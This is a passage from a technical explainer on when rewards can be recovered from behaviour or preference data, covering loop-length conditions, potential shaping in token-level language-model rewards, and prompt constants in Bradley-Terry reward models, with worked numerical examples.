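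Getting from returns to steps is a matter of solving linear equations. Kim and colleagues arrange them in a path matrix A, which has a row for each possible trajectory and a column for each state-action pair. Each entry counts how often the trajectory uses the pair. If r is the list of single-step rewards and G the list of returns, then at γ = 1

A r = G.

With one starting state and weak identifiability already established, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the rank of A equals the number of its columns. In other words, the trajectories must combine the steps in enough different ways for the equations to have a single solution. (With a discount, a visit at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1.)

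The two-room example from the previous section is small enough to work out by hand. At each step the agent stays or switches rooms. Suppose it starts in room 1, the episode lasts two steps, and the reference is uniform with β = γ = 1. The true reward for staying is 0 in room 1 and 2 in room 2. The true reward for switching is 1 from room 1 to room 2 and 0 from room 2 to room 1. The middle four columns of this table are the path matrix.

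| Trajectory | Stay in 1 | Switch 1 to 2 | Stay in 2 | Switch 2 to 1 | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Stay, switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.2% |
| Switch, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75.7% |
| Switch, switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.2% |

An observer who sees only the probabilities takes their logarithms and concludes that the returns are k, k + 1, k + 3 and k + 1, for some unknown k. The first trajectory stays in room 1 twice, so each stay has reward k/2. Subtracting this from the second return leaves 1 + k/2 for switching to room 2. The third trajectory then gives 2 + k/2 for staying in room 2, and the fourth gives k/2 for switching back. These are the true rewards, each shifted by k/2.

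In the previous section, the agent's behaviour in the same two rooms left one number per room undetermined. Now the episode has a deadline, and the agent behaves differently as the deadline approaches. In room 1 it switches 86% of the time with two steps left but only 73% with one step left. The last choice reflects only immediate reward, while the earlier one also reflects what comes afterwards, so comparing the choices separates immediate reward from the value of what follows. An agent that runs forever faces the same future each time it enters a room, so its behaviour doesn't allow this comparison.

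### Why the lengths of loops matter

Suppose instead that the agent can't stay in a room, and that each room has a red door and a blue door that both lead to the other room. There are still four state-action pairs and four two-step trajectories, but each trajectory uses one door in room 1 and one in room 2. Adding 1 to the reward of both doors in room 1 and subtracting 1 from both doors in room 2 leaves every return unchanged. The path matrix has rank 3 instead of 4. Longer episodes don't help, because the agent alternates between the rooms whatever it does, so the length of a trajectory determines how many steps it takes from each room.

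Potential shaping explains the difference between the two examples. It changes the return by γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where s_N is the state in which the episode stops after N steps. Shaping therefore goes undetected only if the potential has the same value in every state where the episode can stop. With the option to stay, a two-step episode can stop in either room, so both rooms must have the same potential. If the agent can only use the doors, a two-step episode always stops in room 1, so the potential of room 2 can take any value.

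Kim and colleagues generalise this with a graph that has a vertex for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can come directly after the first. Suppose the graph is strongly connected, so the agent can get from any vertex to any other. Then a weakly identifiable reward becomes strongly identifiable for all sufficiently long episodes if and only if the lengths of the graph's loops have no common divisor greater than 1. The two-door world fails this condition because all its loops have even length.

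Loops let the agent pass time. If it can go round loops of lengths 2 and 3, it can use up any number of steps from 2 upwards, since every such number is a sum of twos and threes. It can therefore delay setting off for a nearby state so that it arrives at the same step at which it would have reached a distant one. Kim and colleagues call a graph coverable if, for some number n, the agent can reach every vertex in exactly n moves from one of the starting vertices. For strongly connected graphs, this is equivalent to the condition on loops.

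The argument from potential shaping assumed a potential that doesn't change over time. Working backwards from the deadline shows why coverage rules out everything else. Suppose two rewards produce the same behaviour and differ by d. On the last step, behaviour fixes the reward gaps between the actions in each state, so d depends only on the state. On the step before, behaviour in a state s also depends on the value of the states that each action leads to, so d must be equal in all states one step ahead of s. Going back further, d must be equal in all states two steps ahead of s, then three, and so on. If some state can reach every state in exactly n steps, d is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

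This works only if the agent has had time to reach any state before the last n steps begin, so Kim and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery for episodes of at least 2n + 1 steps. In the two rooms with the option to stay, n is 2, so the guarantee begins at five steps, although two steps were enough.

A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if it contains a self-loop, which is an action that leaves the state unchanged. The self-loop is a cycle of length 1, so the cycle lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. Kim and colleagues point out that physical simulations often contain a self-loop, because an object at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it. They also suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze of cheese, scents and traps should give the mouse somewhere to stand still.

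### Testing an environment

Checking every loop is impractical in a large graph, but Kim and colleagues use a 1977 algorithm by Denardo that finds the greatest common divisor of the loop lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows. A standard method labels each vertex with its distance from a starting vertex, then computes, for every arrow from u to v, the distance of u plus 1 minus the distance of v. The greatest common divisor of these numbers equals that of the loop lengths. In the two-door world the numbers are all 0 or 2, so the answer is 2. Allowing the agent to stay in room 1 adds an arrow from a vertex at distance 0 to itself, which contributes a 1, so the greatest common divisor becomes 1 and the environment passes.

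If the graph isn't strongly connected, coverage is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Kim and colleagues provide a slower test for coverage in this case, but leave open the exact condition for identifiability and the question of which environments with random transitions are weakly identifiable.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) answer both questions for any finite environment with a fixed number of steps. They treat the rewards and the values at each step as unknowns in one linear system, with an equation for every action in every state the agent can reach at that step. The reward is strongly identifiable if the equations allow no change to it except adding a constant. Testing this takes polynomial time. Testing weak identifiability can take much longer, because it involves going through trajectories, whose number typically grows exponentially with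 the length of the episode.

Shehab and colleagues tried their test on a five-by-five grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. With 15 steps, the reward was strongly identifiable from any starting cell. When they removed the chance of staying in place, it was no longer strongly identifiable. Every move then changes the colour of the agent's square, as on a chessboard, so every loop has even length.

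### Chance and a known final reward

Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with random transitions and to episodes with a known reward g(s) for finishing in state s. (Kim and colleagues assume that nothing is paid at the end.) They start from the last step, where the formula for the reward becomes

r(s, a) = v(s) + β log(π_last(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) − γE[g(s')].

Here π_last is the policy on the last step, and v(s) is the value of being in s with one step left. Everything on the right except v is known, so there is one unknown per state. Each fixed sequence of actions gives a linear equation in these unknowns. The coefficients are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state, and they form a smaller path matrix with a column for each state instead of each state-action pair.

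The two conditions are full access and full action rank. An environment has full access at a given horizon if the agent can take its last step from any state, and full action rank if the rank of the smaller matrix equals the number of states. By Theorem 4, the two conditions together determine the reward up to a constant, but the ambiguity remains if the environment has full access without full action rank. By Theorem 3, the reward is identifiable only if the environment has full access at some horizon, which may be longer than the one observed.

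In the counterexample with uniformly random transitions, every sequence of actions produces the same expected visits, so all the rows are identical and the rank is 1.

For deterministic transitions, Corollary 1 gives episode lengths that are sufficient to meet these conditions. Suppose the agent can reach every state from the start in at most d moves. If the starting state has a self-loop, d + 1 steps are enough. In the worked example with two rooms, d is 1, which gives the two steps used there. If instead the start lies on two loops whose lengths R and R' have no common divisor greater than 1, d + RR' steps are enough.

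Cao and colleagues illustrate the second case with three states. A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A, so there are loops of lengths 2 and 3 and the guarantee begins at seven steps. Five steps are already enough, because the paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC visit A, B and C (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) times, and these vectors of counts are linearly independent.

### What the result assumes

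An observer can recover single-step rewards only if the episode has a finite horizon, the reward for a step does not depend on when the agent takes it, and the observer knows the final reward.

Without a deadline, behaviour does not change over time, and the reward again has one free number per state, as in the previous section's version of the two rooms.

If the reward may vary with time, the observer can no longer compare early and late choices. In the two rooms, the reward could be 5 higher for switching on the first step and 5 lower for either action in room 2 on the second step, without changing any return. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (2025) gives the time-dependent form of the one-to-one match between rewards and value functions, where the value function is zero at the end.

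An unknown final reward similarly limits what can be identified. Subtracting Φ(s_N) from it cancels the part of potential shaping that depends on where the episode stops, so shaping with any potential is again undetectable.

The assumption that the reward is constant over time can be tested against data. In a three-step episode in the two rooms, the policy consists of five independent numbers, one for the first step, when the agent is certainly in room 1, and two for each later step. The reward has only three unknowns, apart from an additive constant. The other two equations therefore serve as checks, and if they fail, no time-independent reward explains the behaviour. However, the observer has to see the policy separately for each step, which requires many short episodes, whereas one long run would be enough for an agent without a deadline.

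### States that the agent never revisits

One case in Cao and colleagues' proof of Theorem 3 matters more for text than any condition on loop lengths. Suppose the agent leaves its starting state on the first step and can never go back to it. Adding a constant to the reward of every action in that state raises every return by the same amount and changes no decision. The observer therefore can't tell how rewards in the starting state compare with rewards elsewhere, however long the episodes last.

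With deterministic transitions, a similar shift works at a state further along the route if the agent can pass through that state at most once and the episode can't stop there. Adding k to the reward of every action that leaves the state and subtracting γk from the reward of every action that enters it doesn't change the return of any trajectory. For example, if entering was worth 2 and leaving 3, then with γ = 1 and k = 2 these become 0 and 5. (If the starting state meets these conditions, only the addition applies, and all returns rise by k.) Returns stay identifiable up to a constant, but the way a return is divided between the steps can't be identified.

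Shehab and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in two variants of their grid. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced it to travel up the left-hand edge before it could reach the rest of the grid. Neither reward was strongly identifiable, and the ambiguity lay in the strip and the left-hand edge. The rest of the grid still had many loops, but they did not help identify the reward in cells to which the agent could not return. A text that only grows likewise never returns to an earlier state.

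## Why appending tokens leaves only the outcome reward identifiable

When a language model adds a token, the new text still contains the old one. Deleting the last token gives back the previous state, so every state after the prompt has exactly one predecessor. The states therefore form a tree. The prompt is the root, each token leads along a branch to a longer text, and the complete responses are the leaves. Branches never rejoin, and generation never returns to an earlier text. (A state here is a sequence of tokens, not of letters. If a model can write "unhappy" as one token or as two, the two versions are different states.)

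In the two-room world, an agent can reach room 2 by many routes, and the state does not record which one it took. A text contains every token the model has appended, so it determines all the rewards the model received along the way. Rewards spread over many tokens can therefore be replaced by a single reward at the end without changing the model's behaviour.

### Moving the reward to the last token

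Let C(s) be the reward accumulated between the prompt and the text s. Only one path leads to s, so C(s) is a single number, and we can build a potential from it. Set Φ(s) = −C(s) for every unfinished text and Φ = 0 for complete responses, and take γ = 1. If token a leaves the response unfinished, its shaped reward is

r(s, a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s) = r(s, a) − C(s') + C(s) = 0,

because C(s') is C(s) plus r(s, a). If token a completes the response, Φ(s') is zero and the shaped reward is

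r(s, a) + C(s) = R(x, y),

the total for the whole response. Potential shaping has moved everything to the last token. The potential at the prompt is zero, since the model has earned nothing there yet, so every response keeps its old return.

Discounting requires only a small change to the argument. The text shows how many tokens n the model has written, so we can use Φ(s) = −C(s)/γⁿ, where C is now the discounted sum. The last token then gets a reward that equals the old return after discounting.

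The construction fails where paths merge. On a grid, an agent can reach the opposite corner of a block by going up and then right, or right and then up. If one route gives a total reward of 3 and the other gives 5, the accumulated reward at that corner depends on the route, so it can't be used as a potential, which must assign each state a single value.

On the tree, it follows that two token-level rewards differ by potential shaping exactly when their outcome rewards differ by a prompt constant. The telescoping sum from earlier gives one direction, because it shows that shaping changes the return of every response to x by the same amount, −Φ(x). For the other direction, if the outcome rewards differ by c(x), then after both rewards are moved to the last token, they differ by c(x) on each last token and nowhere else. Shaping with a potential of −c(x) at every unfinished text makes up this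 difference, because the potential changes only on the final step.

Behaviour identifies the reward only up to the same classes. When transitions are deterministic, soft-optimal behaviour determines the returns of trajectories from the same start up to a shared constant. For a language model, behaviour therefore determines the outcome reward up to a constant that depends on the prompt, but not how that reward is divided among the tokens.

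*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025) establishes a one-to-one match of this kind between autoregressive and energy-based models. An autoregressive model gives probabilities for the next token, while an energy-based model scores whole sequences and makes the probability of each proportional to the exponential of its score. The match is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, the recursion that links the value of one state to the values of the next. To convert scores into next-token probabilities, one computes values backwards from the leaves, where the value is the score R, to the prompt. The probability of token a after text s is then π_ref(a | s) exp((V(s') − V(s))/β). To convert the probabilities back into scores, one adds up the log-ratios along each response.

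Developers also use the equivalence in the opposite direction, spreading a lump sum over the tokens to give the learning algorithm more detailed feedback. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide a reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in its last layer, which indicate how much each token contributes to the score. They justify this as potential shaping, with the share accumulated so far as the potential. But this potential equals the full score at the end instead of zero, so adding the shares to the original score doubles every return. Doubling doesn't change which response is best, but when there is a penalty for straying from the reference, it has the same effect as halving β. Chan and colleagues also propose a weighted average of the spread-out reward and the lump sum, which restores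 the original total.

The score and the attention weights both come from the finished response, so a token's share can depend on the words that follow it. The accumulated share is therefore not strictly a potential, which must depend only on the text so far. The averaged version still leaves the best policy unchanged because each response has the same total as before.

It may be impossible to tell where along a response the reward falls, even from the training process. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover a token-level reward from a model trained on demonstrations, and note that such a reward is unique only up to potential shaping. They then train the model further with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the probability of each token according to the rewards that follow it. One of their baselines gives the same total reward all at the end token.

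Moving reward between tokens changes the feedback on each token by an amount that depends only on the text before it, so the change averages out of the update. Li and colleagues prove this for shaping by the value function. The token-by-token reward and the lump sum therefore move the model in the same direction on average. Any difference in results must come from noise or from details of the training program, such as limits on the size of each update.

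### A two-token example

Suppose the only tokens are a and b, and every response to a certain prompt is two tokens long. The reference is uniform and β = 1. The model picks a first with probability 0.8. After a, it picks a again with probability 0.75, and after b, it picks a with probability 0.5. So the responses aa, ab, ba and bb have probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The easiest reward to compute is the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token. For a as the first token, it is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470. Moving this reward to the end of the response aa adds it to the second token's 0.405, for a total of 0.875. This equals log(0.6/0.25), the log-ratio for the whole response.

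A third reward makes the first token misleading by giving −3 for starting with a and 4 for starting with b. Its second-token rewards are set so that every return is 2 higher than before.

| Token | Probability | Implicit reward | Moved to the end | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0 | −3 |
| b first | 0.2 | −0.916 | 0 | 4 |
| a after a | 0.75 | 0.405 | 0.875 | 5.875 |
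| b after a | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.223 | 4.777 |
| a after b | 0.5 | 0 | −0.916 | −2.916 |
| b after b | 0.5 | 0 | −0.916 | −2.916 |

We can check that all three rewards give the same policy by starting with the second token. Nothing follows it, so its probabilities depend only on the reward gap between the two options. After a, the gap is log 3 (about 1.10) under each reward, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. After b, the gap is zero, so each option has a probability of 0.5.

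The first token also depends on the value of what follows. If the two possible last tokens are equally likely under the reference and have rewards r₁ and r₂, the value of a text with one token to go is log(½e^r₁ + ½e^r₂).

| Quantity | Implicit reward | Moved to the end | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after a | 0 | 0.470 | 5.470 |
| Value after b | 0 | −0.916 | −2.916 |
| Reward for a plus value after a | 0.470 | 0.470 | 2.470 |
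| Reward for b plus value after b | −0.916 | −0.916 | 1.084 |
| Gap | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

The gap is log 4 in each case, so the odds of a over b are 4 to 1 and the probability of a is 0.8. Under the third reward, the model usually starts with a, even though a earns 7 points less than b, because the tokens that can follow a earn so much more.

A token's reward and the value that follows it affect the choice only through their sum, and only differences in that sum between tokens in the same position matter. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds the same limit under a much stronger assumption, that the new policy is exactly a Bayesian update of the reference policy on some piece of evidence. The log-ratio of the two policies then measures how strongly the evidence supports each option, but the update does not determine how to split this quantity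 into reward and value, or the absolute level of the reward in any context.

### Counting what behaviour fixes

The example has six token rewards and three free potentials (at the prompt, after a and after b). That leaves three identified numbers, the differences among the four outcome rewards. They correspond to the three independent probabilities the observer started with (0.8, 0.75 and 0.5).

As in the earlier count for general environments, behaviour in any tree leaves one number undetermined for each state where the agent chooses. With k tokens to choose from and M unfinished texts, behaviour therefore identifies M(k − 1) numbers. There are M(k − 1) + 1 complete responses, so these numbers are exactly enough to determine the differences between the responses' outcome rewards.

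An observer cannot tell how a response's total reward is divided among its tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, only one number in 100,000 is free, but there is a free number at every point where reward could pass from one token to the next. The observer also cannot tell which of two candidate next tokens has the higher immediate reward if the response continues after either, because the two longer texts have separate potentials. The comparison is possible if both tokens end the response, as they do at a length limit.

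The half of Kim and colleagues' theorem on loop lengths that rules out identifying single-step rewards assumes a strongly connected graph. Text generation never satisfies this assumption, so the result here does not follow from the theorem, even though a tree has no loops.

A one-word answer shows that the assumption matters. If the model outputs "yes" or "no" and stops, neither choice can follow the other, so the graph is not coverable in Kim and colleagues' sense. Yet behaviour determines the difference between the two rewards, which is all that strong identifiability requires. With longer responses, strong identifiability fails because there are too few paths, not because the graph isn't coverable. In the two-token example, the path matrix has only four rows, too few to determine six rewards.

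We can also find the free numbers one at a time, using the shift from the previous section for states that the agent never revisits. Each unfinished text after the prompt allows one such shift, which moves reward between the single token that led to it and the tokens that can follow it. The prompt has no earlier token to take reward from, so a shift there raises all returns by the same amount, the prompt constant. Each shift changes one potential, and together the shifts generate the whole class.

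The same freedom appears inside the network. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but gives a different Q-function and a different reward. In the example, the model chooses a token at three texts, so the logits have three free shifts, which match the three free potentials.

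*LC-ERD* (2026), which extracts rewards from logits to improve a model's reasoning, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the softmax anchors the potential and "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity", leaving a unique reward of minimal norm (the smallest in overall size). But probabilities sum to one under every reward in the class, so this constraint cannot distinguish between them. Normalising the logits so that every value is zero selects one reward, the implicit one, but that is a convention, like measuring heights from sea level.

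The implicit reward is not the smallest in the class either, if size means the sum of squares. In the two-token example, its sum of squares is 1.71, but another reward gives the same policy with a sum of squares of 1.12. That reward is 0.414 and −0.414 for the first token, 0.756 and −0.342 after a, and −0.207 for both tokens after b. Even if a method did find the smallest reward, nothing in the model's behaviour implies that the true reward is small.

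### Every model is soft-optimal for some reward

So far we have assumed that the model is soft-optimal and asked which rewards could explain its behaviour. On a tree, we cannot use that behaviour to test the assumption.

Rafailov and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that, for a fixed reference and β, rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one in text generation. The reversed recursion described earlier gives the reward behind a given Q-function, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s'). To see that this reward is unique, suppose two different rewards had the same Q-function. Among the steps where they differ, choose one with no further differences after it. All later rewards agree, so V(s') is the same under both. But the immediate rewards differ, so the Q-values at this step must differ too, which contradicts the assumption. Because text generation never returns to an earlier state, the proof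 can start at the leaves and does not need the discount below 1 that Cao and colleagues relied on.

Any set of logits can serve as a Q-function, so every language model that gives each token nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates the result for a method of training models to reason, writing the Q-function as β log π(a | s) + V(s). The model's probabilities supply the first term but don't determine V(s).

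Because the lemma makes it easy to represent a model as an optimiser, we learn little from the representation. A table of word-pair frequencies that generates each word from only the previous one is exactly soft-optimal for its implicit reward, though nobody would say that it plans. A network with random weights is also soft-optimal for its implicit reward. If we take the model itself as the reference, the reward that explains it is zero everywhere. If we take a uniform reference, the reward is the log-probability of each token plus a constant.

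Behaviour alone therefore cannot refute the claim that a language model optimises something. The claim gets its content from elsewhere, such as a record of how developers trained the model or a restriction on the form of the reward. (A sampler that never picks unlikely tokens is a technical exception, since it would take a reward of minus infinity to rule them out.)

In a grid world, by contrast, behaviour can contradict the model. Suppose an agent can reach the same cell by going up and then right, or right and then up, with the same number of steps left. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the cell and the time remaining, so the agent's next move must have the same probabilities after both routes. If it turns left 70% of the time after one route and 40% after the other, no reward of the form r(s, a) can explain this, even one that changes over time. In text, the two routes would lead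 to different states, so a model can continue "salt and pepper" and "pepper and salt" differently, and some reward will always fit its behaviour.

A grid allows a further check if the reward depends only on the agent's cell. The bottom-left cell and the cell diagonally next to it share two neighbours. For an agent that runs forever with a uniform reference, the odds of moving to one of these neighbours over the other depend only on the two neighbours' values, so the odds must be the same from both cells. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues generalises this check to a test for rewards that don't depend on the action. On a tree, no two texts share a next state, so the test can never rule out a reward that depends only on the text reached.

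Behaviour can fit the soft-optimal model even when paths merge, as they do on a grid. Cao and colleagues' one-to-one match between rewards and value functions holds in any finite environment with a discount below 1. So an agent on a grid that runs forever, chooses by cell alone and gives every move some probability is soft-optimal for some reward r(s, a). An agent's choices can contradict the model only if they depend on something the state leaves out, such as the agent's route, or if the observer restricts the reward. A text records the whole route, so in text generation the omitted influence would have to come from outside the text, for instance if a provider replaced the model between two samples.

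## Inferring the reward from preference comparisons

A preference dataset records which of two responses to a prompt a labeller preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a labeller prefers y to y' with probability p, the log-odds give the difference in outcome reward between the two:

R(x, y) − R(x, y') = log(p/(1 − p)).

Estimating this difference precisely takes many labels, because each label is a single random draw. If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 choose y, the estimated difference is 0.99, with a standard error of 0.23.

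Adding a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the rewards of both responses leaves their difference unchanged. Same-prompt comparisons can therefore determine the outcome reward only up to such a constant, the same limit that applies to soft-optimal behaviour. They also contain no information about which tokens the reward came from.

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave a single constant undetermined, shared by all starting states. It assumes that labellers also compare trajectories with different starts. For a language model, that would mean asking whether a good soup recipe is better than a mediocre proof. Reward modelling normally compares two responses to the same prompt, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A dataset with a thousand prompts then leaves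 at least a thousand constants undetermined.

The constants do no harm if the reward is only used to choose between answers to the same prompt. But a developer might also use reward scores to find prompts that a model handles badly, or to keep only responses above a fixed score. Both uses compare scores across prompts, which the data don't support. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once we know the reward of one reference response. Here we would need to know the reward of one reference response for every prompt. Setting those rewards to zero would be only a convention, like the anchor action in econometrics.

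### Putting responses on one scale

Preference comparisons form a graph with a dot for each response and a line between any two that someone has compared. Differences in reward add up along a path, so if A is worth 1 more than B and B is worth 2 more than C, then A is worth 3 more than C, even if nobody compared them. If no path joins two responses, the comparisons don't determine their relative worth. Fang and colleagues therefore require the graph to be connected in order to identify all the rewards up to one constant. If the graph has n responses in k separate groups, the comparisons determine n − k independent differences.

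When every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, there are at least as many groups as prompts. A dataset of 50,000 prompts with one pair each contains 100,000 responses in 50,000 groups, so it can determine 50,000 differences, one per prompt. Four connected responses per prompt would give three differences per prompt but still no link between prompts. Public leaderboards that rank language models avoid this problem because they estimate one number for each model, so a comparison on any prompt links two models, and such links soon connect all the models.

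A connection between two responses can be too weak to be useful. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in an estimated difference by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor. Repeated comparisons of a pair are resistors in parallel, so 100 of them have a resistance of 0.01 ohms, while the links of a chain are in series, so their resistances add up. The main part of the bound grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two responses, and a second part depends on how well connected the whole graph is.

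For two responses of nearly equal reward, 100 comparisons give an estimate of the reward difference with a standard error of 0.2. If ten such pairs form a chain, the standard error for the difference between its ends is 0.63. But chains can also help, because a comparison is less informative when the two rewards are far apart. If A is worth 4 more than C, almost everyone prefers A, and 100 direct comparisons give a standard error of 0.75. If B lies halfway between them, splitting the 100 comparisons evenly between A against B and B against C reduces the standard error to 0.62.

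### When each pair has only one label

The argument so far relies on knowing p, but many preference datasets contain only one label for each pair. If we estimate a separate reward for every response and the one label favours y over y', increasing the gap between their rewards always improves the fit, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

Fang and colleagues cite the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. The best-fitting rewards are finite and unique (up to a constant) only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. A prompt with one pair and one label can't meet this condition, because one of its responses has never won.

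A trained reward model still gives finite scores because it uses the same parameters for all prompts, rather than estimating each response's reward separately. It is a neural network that computes R(x, y) from the text of prompt x and response y. *ResponseRank* (2025) attributes the finite gaps between scores to the network's smoothness, which forces similar pairs of responses to have similar gaps.

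Suppose, for example, that a reward model can only give a bonus w for politeness. The dataset has 100 prompts, each with a polite and a blunt answer, and the polite answer wins 73 times. The best fit is w = 0.99, the same as if 100 people had judged one pair and 73 had preferred the polite answer. Another explanation, which fits the labels even better, is that the labellers never make mistakes and politeness improves the answer to 73 of the prompts and worsens it for the other 27. The dataset can't show which explanation is right, because it never repeats a prompt.

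There is some evidence that pooling works. In *ResponseRank*'s experiments on synthetic data, where the true rewards are known, the gaps learnt by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true gaps. The paper warns that this information can be weak and noisy, and that if labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, there is no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The network will still score both, and the scores will look comparable.

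### What the noise model supplies

The Bradley-Terry formula follows if labellers choose like the people in the econometric model, with a random Gumbel-distributed shock to each option. Here the shock is the labeller's error in judging a response. If the errors are independent and have scale τ, the probability of preferring y is

p = σ((R(x, y) − R(x, y'))/τ).

The data determine only the ratio of the reward gap to τ, so multiplying all the rewards and τ by ten changes nothing observable. Setting τ = 1, as is usual, means measuring reward in units of the labellers' noise.

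This choice affects training because if labellers are twice as erratic, every inferred reward gap halves, so a gap of 2 becomes 1. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.5, a soft-optimal model then picks the better of two answers 88% of the time instead of 98%. The same β therefore allows a larger departure from the reference model when labellers are less erratic.

The ratio between inferred reward gaps also depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, we get Thurstone's model, which predates Bradley and Terry's. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and C to D 98.2% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between C and D is 4.0 times the gap between A and B. Under Thurstone's model with equal variances, it is 3.4 times. Under both models, A is better than B, C is better than D, and the gap between C and D is larger.

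### Responses that divide opinion

Both models so far assume that every response produces the same amount of noise. In practice, people may agree about one answer and disagree sharply about another. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

p = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ (in this formula only) is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential.

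The extra flexibility reduces identifiability. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that adding a constant to all the means leaves every preference probability unchanged, as does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. When both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier can differ between prompts.

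The ambiguity is even greater when each prompt has few responses. Three responses have three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the free constant and multiplier leaves four unknowns, but there are only three pairs to compare. It takes at least four responses to have as many pairs as unknowns.

The paper's remedy is to ask two further questions about each response on its own, namely whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. (These thresholds are unrelated to the noise scale τ.) Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution reaches q₁ and q₂. Then (r − τ₁)/s = z₁ and (r − τ₂)/s = z₂. These two equations have the solution

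s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", and that 84% of people find response A acceptable and 50% find it good. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% find response B acceptable and 50% find it good, B also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2. In a direct comparison, people would prefer A to B 50% of the time, which would not show that B is more divisive.

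Since the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also remove the prompt constant, provided that people apply the same standard of "good" to soup recipes and proofs. The experiments did not test this assumption with people. The anchor labels came from external reward models or from language models acting as judges, with thresholds at set quantiles of their scores. A reward model fitted to same-prompt comparisons has an arbitrary level on each prompt, so anchors taken from its scores would include the arbitrary levels they are supposed to remove.

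### When no reward fits

The reward gaps inferred from different comparisons may be inconsistent, as with the labeller who sometimes clicks at random. For a reward to fit, the log-odds must sum to zero around any closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Each comparison has log-odds of log 2, so the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and no reward can produce these preferences. The same majorities can arise even when each labeller is consistent, for example from three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

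The rule is restrictive when there are many comparisons. Among n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, whose preference probabilities could in principle all vary independently, but a Bradley-Terry reward has only n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, 9 parameters determine all 45 probabilities.

However, the rule can be used to detect a failure only if the comparisons form a loop. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no loops, so some outcome reward always fits its preference probabilities, just as some reward always fits a language model's behaviour.

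If no reward fits all the preferences, the inferred reward depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect. In the example, a reward can fit any two of the three comparisons perfectly. If the comparison between C and A is missing, the order from best to worst is A, B, C. If the missing pair is A and B, the order is B, C, A, and if it is B and C, the order is C, A, B.

Dong and colleagues also ask how the reward model's internal representation affects the problem. A typical reward model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding, and computes the score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. They prove that a reward's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts the preferences than the true probabilities would, is the sum of two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement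 cost comes from preferences that no single score can satisfy.

In the three-way loop, an embedding that can't distinguish A from C makes the preferences look evenly balanced. The best reward then predicts 50% for every pair, which gives an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses reveals the loop, but the best reward still gives all three the same score. The excess loss is again 0.057, but now all of it is agreement cost.

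On synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate embedding size. If an embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a sufficiently flexible scoring function could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well. The higher loss at large sizes must therefore come from restrictions on the scoring function, too little data or imperfect training.

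### Return and regret

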